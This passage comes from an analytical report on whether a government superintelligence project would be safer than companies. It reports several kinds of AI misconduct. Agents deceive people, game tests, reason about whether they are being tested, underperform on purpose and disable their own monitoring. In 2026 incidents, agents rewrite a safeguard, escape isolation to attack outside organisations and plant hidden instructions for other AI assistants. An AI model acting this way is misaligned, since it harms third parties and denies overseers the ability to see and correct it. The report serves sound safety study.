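The announcement alarmed Americans. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might take over the computer industry. That year the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield, the Air Force an assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. The vehicle eventually followed roads slowly, but shadows could cause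 errors, and DARPA ended work on it in the late 1980s. The initiative sped up work on computers with many processors and produced some useful technology, but it did not achieve machine intelligence.

These programmes support part of the pursuit premise, since governments paid for ambitious AI research out of fear of a rival. The Americans were reacting partly to a Japanese threat that turned out to be much smaller than it looked. The programmes also support Thierer's argument that officials may back the wrong technical approach. But they do not show that a state-led project would fail today. In the 1980s nobody knew how to build a very capable AI system, whereas a government now could take over methods that already work in companies.

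These programmes also do not show that states can keep control of powerful AI, since their systems were far too weak to test it. But their failure is a reminder that a government might spend a great deal of money, provoke its rivals and get very little, an outcome that arguments about domination and disaster can easily overlook.

### Why the historical record is hard to read

The nuclear, biological and cyber cases in this debate are famous mostly because something went wrong. Nobody has a comparable list of secret programmes that ran for decades without serious trouble, so it is impossible to say how often such programmes fail.

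Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the wider community and 29 caused deaths. Even this count does not give a rate, because it does not include how many laboratories there were or how much dangerous work they did. Nobody knows what share of the world's high-risk laboratories secret military programmes ran, or what share of the leaks they caused. If they ran a tenth of the laboratories and caused half the leaks, the conditions premise would have strong support, but if they caused only a tenth, secrecy and military purpose would seem to make no difference.

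Secrecy also hides accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the 1972 treaty took effect, but says there were almost certainly others. The true record could be much worse than the public one. It could also include many programmes that outsiders have never heard of because they were uneventful.

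Serious accidents also happen in open programmes that face no military rivalry. In April 1955 the US government licensed a new polio vaccine within a day, under political pressure to move quickly. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. The resulting infections severely paralysed 164 people and killed ten.

Doctors noticed that the cases were among children who had received Cutter's vaccine, and the company's product was off the market before the end of the month. After Sverdlovsk, by contrast, Soviet officials maintained a false story for more than a decade. Openness helped people find the cause of the Cutter accident and stop the harm, though it did not prevent the accident. Even in this case, health authorities and the public did not see a report linking another manufacturer's vaccine to 37 cases.

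The best-supported finding is therefore that people in secret programmes delayed bad news after accidents or hid it from officials who needed it. This happened in several countries and with very different technologies. There is weaker evidence that such programmes have more accidents, and hardly any for the control premise, because none of these technologies had aims of its own.

### How AI differs from germs, worms and bombs

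The table compares a superintelligence with the technologies in the historical cases.

| | Can it spread by itself? | Can it plan around people's efforts to stop it? | How well can its makers test it? | What does it need to keep going? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | No | No | Parts often, whole explosions rarely | People to maintain and use it |
| Pathogen | Yes | No, though it can evolve | In animals, but only to a limited extent in people | Living hosts |
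| Computer worm | Yes | No, beyond what its makers programmed | Repeatedly, on isolated machines | Vulnerable computers |
| Superintelligence | Probably, if it can reach other computers | Yes, if it has a reason to | Repeatedly, but it might recognise a test | Powerful computers and electricity |

The biggest reason to expect AI to be harder to control than a virus or a computer worm is that it could plan. When officials in Aralsk closed the railway, the smallpox virus could not look for another way out. WannaCry's code contained a weakness that let one person stop most of its spread, and the worm could not repair it. A superintelligence with the goal of staying in operation could look for such weaknesses before anyone used them. The filter at Sverdlovsk was missing whether or not anyone checked, but a superintelligence might deceive its operators by behaving well only while they seemed to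 be watching.

Other differences favour the people trying to keep control. Developers can run the same AI model thousands of times in simulated emergencies, change one detail and see what happens. They can go back to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly. They can record everything a model writes and examine the calculations inside it, although they do not yet understand most of what they find. Biologists could not safely test how a weaponised strain of smallpox would spread through a city, and the designers of Castle Bravo discovered their mistake only when the bomb exploded.

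Because a model can be copied, many researchers can study it at once, but one stolen or escaped copy could be as capable as the original and could make more copies. Germs also multiply, but each new outbreak takes time to grow, while someone with enough computers could start thousands of copies of an AI system almost immediately.

The most useful difference may be that AI needs so much computing power. A government can find the data centre that trains a leading model and cut off its electricity, whereas nobody can switch off a virus. But running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, so an escaped copy might fit into an ordinary commercial data centre among thousands of legitimate programs. If a superintelligence needed far more computing power to run than today's models, fewer data centres could host an escaped copy, at least until someone, perhaps the system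 itself, found a more efficient way to run it.

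## What tests of current models show

Researchers can test directly whether AI models resist their operators, which nuclear and biological weapons could not show. By December 2026, tests of the two parts of the control premise had found many small failures to follow operators' intentions and much less resistance to correction. All the models tested were far weaker than a superintelligence.

### Cheating

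A model cheats when it reaches a goal by a shortcut its instructions forbid. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this in hacking exercises, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without attacking anything except the target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes broke the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The true rates may be higher, because the AI monitor that AISI used to detect cheating probably missed some cases.

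AISI accidentally made one exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker defences. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but either way an operator can't find out what a model did just by asking it.

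More capable models did not cheat more often in these exercises, and AISI concludes that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. Figures from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, suggest the same. The tracker measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

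| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, so the order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

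Cheating shows that the process described earlier, in which a model learns to get results in ways its makers did not want, happens in real systems. An agent that deletes someone else's file is not trying to gain power, but a government that put a cheating model in charge of cyber operations could suffer serious harm even if the model had no long-term goals.

### Staying within limits

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model's abilities and safety:

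| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past a safety monitor that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or a refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

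OpenAI wrote the tests in the first two rows after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. It designed the hacking test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Of these tests, the monitor test comes closest to measuring whether a model accepts correction, and Astra passed it every time.

These are large improvements, and they count against the idea that current methods can't restrain capable models. But OpenAI's more realistic test still found serious failures. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents and had each model redo the last step in a simulation. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times for things a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 times for Sol. In one case, a safeguard prevented Astra from releasing code that nobody had reviewed, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow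 an exception. The monitor found no sign of a wider plan against the users. Astra's rate is about one task in 1,600, which would mean more than 600 such actions a day in an agency that gave its agents a million similar tasks daily.

AISI also tested Astra before its release, using simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more clearly, it attacked them in only 2 of 500. Clear instructions seem to help a great deal, but operators have to foresee what to forbid. Astra often asked for permission first, then sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

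GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests it more often failed to mention that a problem, such as a missing file, had kept it from doing its work.

### Acting in secret

Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its operators don't want, is closer to what critics of state projects fear. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to remove it through training. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, though some serious cases remained.

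Such tests often push a model towards misbehaviour, so they are weak evidence of how common it is in normal use. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Hopman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in more realistic settings where they could benefit from protecting themselves, gaining resources or preserving their goals. The agents very rarely schemed, even when they had a lot to gain. Adding instructions designed to make an agent more independent and driven could produce high rates of scheming, but instructions taken from real products seldom did. The high rates were also sensitive to small changes. In one case, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59 per cent to 3 per cent.

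This is probably the best evidence against expecting today's agents to seek power by default. It is less reassuring about a military programme, which might have reasons to forcefully instruct a system to complete its mission.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Astra for OpenAI. In one test, Astra labelled data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran the test on Astra another 20,000 times, adding an explanation of the harm that false labels would cause. Astra falsified labels in none of these runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate.

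### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. The models Schoen and colleagues studied acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested than when they thought they were not. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from models getting better at recognising tests.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can count how often they mention being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra mentioned it in 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In Apollo's tests, Astra's figure was 41.1 per cent, rising to 50.6 per cent when it reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of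 misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

Astra's stated recognition of tests probably can't explain all of its improvement. If it had recognised half of the labelling runs as tests and behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate in the other half would be 0.34 per cent, about a hundredth of Sol's. OpenAI also found that Astra had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol in coding tasks where neither model mentioned a test.

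But a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, and nobody knows how often this happens. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI could not agree whether some Claude models behaved better than the unusually aggressive Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. Hopman and colleagues, however, thought test recognition was unlikely to explain the low rates they found.

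Written reasoning is also becoming less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did. It expects monitors to catch many highly destructive acts from the actions alone, but deliberate underperformance is much harder to tell from genuine failure. In a passage quoted by Transformer, an AI policy publication, OpenAI wrote that if Astra were secretly underperforming on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI warned that if later models continue the trend, it could soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

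### Whether good behaviour carries over

Nobody can train a model on every situation it will face, so its good behaviour has to carry over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, found that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

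A developer in a hurry could train a model on cases like those in a test and get an excellent score without making the model any safer in other situations. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has had this effect, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

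In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the calculations inside models, was less optimistic than Kutasov and colleagues. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was a general judgement in a statement of research plans, so it doesn't refute the earlier experiments. Together, the update and the experiments suggest that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct can work, but developers can't yet count on it.

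### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, but the company had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

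Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, but mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

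Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not find that the models were dangerously misaligned. But their reason for thinking the risk was low would not apply to a superintelligence, and may not apply to ordinary models for much longer. METR had far more access for its November review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

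### Systems smarter than their testers

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones (evhub 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). These views are compatible because a superintelligence would differ from today's models in ways that make tests less informative.

Testers have to be able to recognise bad work. They can check whether a coding agent deleted a file, but they might not notice a hidden flaw in a weapon design that no human could have produced. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that a model may recognise a test without testers noticing, and that a model's abilities and behaviour could change suddenly as developers make it larger.

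What matters most for the control premise is how a superintelligence would behave if it could take over, and this is also the hardest thing to test. Today's models may leave their operators in charge partly because they have no realistic way to take over. Testers would have to give a superintelligence either a real chance to do so, which would be reckless, or a fake one, which it might recognise. Good results from weaker models can still show which training methods work on them, but cannot show that those methods will keep working on more capable models.

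### Models in classified programmes

Nearly all the published results are for commercial models, and a government could train a military model very differently. It might reward success in simulated battles, or train a commercial model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons. Such changes could affect whether the model accepts correction. The government could run good tests for this itself, as AISI does, but outsiders would see only the results it chose to release.

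Evaluators depend on permission even in private companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A military programme would have the same reason to withhold evidence, and could also make publishing it a crime.

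## Incidents with AI in government and company hands

In 2026, AI agents being tested by a British government institute and two American companies attacked real people and organisations without being told to. Unlike simulations, these incidents tested the operators as well as the models.

### The British institute's agents

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). It tests models rather than building them, but the incident during its cyber testing is the closest known case to a state project losing track of its own AI agents.

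From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI had seven models try to break into two simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

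Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It submitted a change containing malicious code to a public software project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It created fake accounts to vouch for the change, wrote to the project's maintainers under invented names, and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also posted a supposedly independent review from another of its accounts. It delayed that post "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

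Agents in separate runs also began to help each other, although nobody had set them up to work together. One left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts.

The attacks failed. A maintainer refused the code, and the member of the public who tried it used an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to. AISI found no real-world harm from the attacks, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being careful.

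On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which the agent was using to get around restrictions on the software site. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. By then the unsanctioned activity had lasted about three days. AISI had general monitoring for its systems but did not monitor the test as it ran.

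### Why it happened

AISI gave several causes. The agents were persistent, and deceiving people was one way they found to reach the goal. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went outside the rules even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI had also judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

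The institute also urged caution. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safety filters to see the most the models could do. The public can't get the models without those filters. No agent broke out of the sandbox, which separates a test from AISI's other systems, and none attacked those systems. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

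Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. AISI had more reason than most to expect them, because it had published its findings on cheating in hacking exercises on July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action. It still ran a very hard test on the open internet. Sagan found that the organisations that handled American nuclear weapons likewise often failed to act on their own near misses.

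### Whether the model recognised real people

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out how much this mattered. They took the summary of past work that the agent relied on just before it submitted the malicious code, and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the agent continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

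Once the researchers had added about four facts, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. It often had bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked after the researchers had given them enough information to say, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

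Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The replays may exaggerate it, because a model that correctly recognises that it is in a simulation has less reason to stop. Even so, a model's good answers about the rules don't prove that it will follow them many hours into a difficult task.

The AISI incident was only a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. The institute could stop the agents at any time, and did so as soon as it noticed them. The incident is strong evidence that capable agents may act against their operators' intentions, but almost no evidence that they resist correction, since no agent tried to keep itself running.

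### What the institute changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, says AISI had made the three changes it promised. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Under the original plan, staff must justify giving an agent internet access each time, and must check that the task can be solved in the intended way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, which AISI describes as a first phase.

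The limits on internet access are probably the most valuable change, because they would have stopped most of July's attacks regardless of the model's reasoning. Monitoring is less dependable. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties monitors rely on are weakening. In October, AISI (2026) had already concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

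This precaution makes the test less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it too. A government that wants to know what a cyberweapon can do will be tempted to make the test more realistic again.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's case is more alarming than AISI's because OpenAI's agents did break through their isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May. Agents in training were supposed to work alone and offline, but they shared an internal server from which they could install software. They began leaving notes for each other on the server, then found a way to reach the internet through it.

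An internal team saw some of this in late May. On July 4 the agents' heavy use knocked the server out. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents had been communicating. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the notes, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

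Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and they were stuck on a hacking test. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions. They divided up the work and followed each other's instructions. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead after another posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. By July 19 agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

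As at AISI, near-impossible tasks made the problem worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but continued because they had read that the test also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved these agents' scores.

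Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI had its own security alert on July 19, connected it to the intrusion the next day, and went public on July 21. OpenAI had a monitor that could read agents' reasoning, but had not been running it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the monitor's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

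OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model's weights, delayed major training runs and told staff to pause any activity that sets off a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments, which the company had tested by having its strongest models attack them. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses itself, but they suggest that containment needs constant testing as models improve.

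The lost warning from May resembles what happened after the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, where people who knew about a problem didn't tell those who needed to act. OpenAI had no secret police or official cover story, so it seems ordinary communication failures inside an organisation can be enough to keep a warning from the people who need it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, according to the law firm Lowenstein. None of the affected organisations had noticed. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in August in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

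In all four cases the instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left access open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. Its stopping was partly luck, because it continued in most replays.

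Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A monitor that Anthropic later tried on the transcripts made a similar mistake, missing the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. However, another kind of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

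### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's monitors

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was arguably worse than the breach, because for about three months the government could not fix the vulnerability or check for itself whether the effects were minor. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

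On October 20 OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These two cases are more relevant to the control premise than the attacks on outsiders, because operators who can't see what an agent is doing don't know when to stop it, even if the agent is only trying to finish its work. But OpenAI did find out what its agents were doing, so it could still correct them.

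### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. It was the deadliest disputed case of the year, though the AI system did not act against its operators. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

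Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

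A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and at that pace approval could become a formality. But many officers can share the work, so the pace does not prove that anyone approved the school without looking properly. Outdated intelligence can also lead to the wrong building being bombed, whether or not software helped choose the target. To blame over-reliance on AI, investigators would have to show that people would probably have caught the mistake if they had trusted the system less.

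If they show that, Minab will be a case of gradual delegation and will support the part of the conditions premise about military purpose. It would still provide no evidence about whether AI systems resist their operators.

### Comparing the institute with the companies

The table compares the three disclosures of that summer, using Lowenstein's comparison and the organisations' own accounts.

| | AISI | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents |
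|---|---|---|---|
| How agents got online | AISI allowed it | They broke through their isolation | A configuration error |
| Who noticed first | AISI | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| Time before the operator noticed | About 3 days | 9 days after agents obtained Hugging Face logins | Months, for the earliest |
| From noticing to public disclosure | 7 days | 2 days | 9 days at most |

AISI did no better than OpenAI and Anthropic at preventing incidents, and perhaps did worse. All three ran models without the safeguards that protect ordinary customers, but the two companies, unlike AISI, intended to keep their agents off the open internet.

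AISI detected the problem fastest, but partly by luck, since the activity might have continued for longer if its agent had not turned to an anonymity network. OpenAI's nine days also make its detection look better than it was, because its internal team had seen forbidden internet access nearly eight weeks before the July alert.

AISI handled disclosure well. It published its report within a week, worked with the software site to notify users, and later shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review. The companies' record is mixed. OpenAI took two days to explain the Hugging Face attack, after the victim had already gone public, but the Australian government waited about three months to hear about Medicare. Anthropic disclosed attacks that the victims had not noticed and might never have discovered. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt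 to show off the developers' tools. That motive would make little sense for AISI, which has no models to sell.

Three organisations are far too few to show that state bodies are better or worse than companies. If all three had been equally good at detection, AISI would have had a one in three chance of being the fastest. The cases also aren't fully independent. Mythos 5 caused most of AISI's incident and the worst of Anthropic's, and one outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's models went wrong.

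Incident rates don't show whether governments or companies are more careful with AI. Agents attacked outsiders in about one in 12 of AISI's runs. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. These rates can't be compared directly, because AISI's comes from a single hard exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic's covers months of testing. The public also doesn't know how many incidents other organisations have missed or kept quiet.

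AISI is also unusual for a state body, because its job is to find dangerous behaviour in AI models and tell people about it, and much of its work is public. It published its first account of its incident a week after discovering it, whereas the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab by November 26, almost nine months after the war with Iran began.

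## Would a state project be safer than companies?

The incidents of 2026 are too few to show whether governments or companies handle AI more safely, so the comparison must rest mostly on how each would organise the work. The conditions premise depends on this comparison, because if competing companies were just as likely as a central project to lose control of a superintelligence, the danger would come from the technology, and state rivalry and secrecy would add little to it.

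Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for government custody of superintelligence in *Situational Awareness*. He writes that he would almost never support heavy government involvement in an industry but changed his mind about AI after joining an AI company. He thinks start-ups can't protect a superintelligence from spies, that no chief executive should command one, and that competition could push companies to neglect safety. Many critics of a central project share these worries about companies but doubt that a government would do better.

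### Rivals at home and abroad

Suppose five companies each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is about 23 per cent, so a single project would be safer even if it were four times as dangerous as any one company. But the companies' failures would probably not be independent, because they use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. If their methods all worked or all failed together, the chance of at least one losing control would be 5 per cent however many companies there were.

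Merging the companies would not end competition completely. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams inside a single project could still race each other. Rival companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and build safer products, at least if customers can tell which products are safer. A government could also slow a race between companies by regulating them. The United States had done little of this by December 2026, when its review of new models was still officially voluntary.

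A state project's effect on China could matter more than its effect at home. If the United States pooled its companies' chips, it might gain a longer lead and have more time to pause. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, or try to slow the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought guesses that centralising would intensify the race with China, which could cancel out the benefit of ending the race between American companies.

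### Security against theft

Aschenbrenner's case is strongest on security. He thinks that if Chinese intelligence made stealing a model's weights its top priority, a private company probably couldn't stop it. Researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and secure rooms to work in, and the government would have to guard the data centres.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, reached a similar conclusion in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators, and company insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They also describe attacks costing about $20,000 that could put a multi-billion-dollar facility out of action for six months. Such an attack could also lead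 to theft, because a project in a close race might have to move its work to a less secure data centre. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, which makes these reports hard to check.

Poor security could also directly cause a loss of control. A former Israeli intelligence hacker told Gladstone AI that the worst outcome would be an American superweapon with a Chinese or Russian backdoor, which spies could plant by tampering with the training data. The operators might believe they controlled the system until it obeyed someone else.

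A single project would not necessarily be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but Forethought expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks. The Manhattan Project had strict government security, and Stalin still got the design of the bomb. The government could instead protect several companies, or make them meet a high security standard. The threat of theft is therefore a good reason for the government to help with security, but it is a reason for a central project only if the government can't protect several companies at once.

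### The power to halt

In a central project, one order could stop all the leading American work, whereas competing companies would each fear falling behind if they stopped first. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying about a domestic rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a halt would be easier to arrange with fewer developers.

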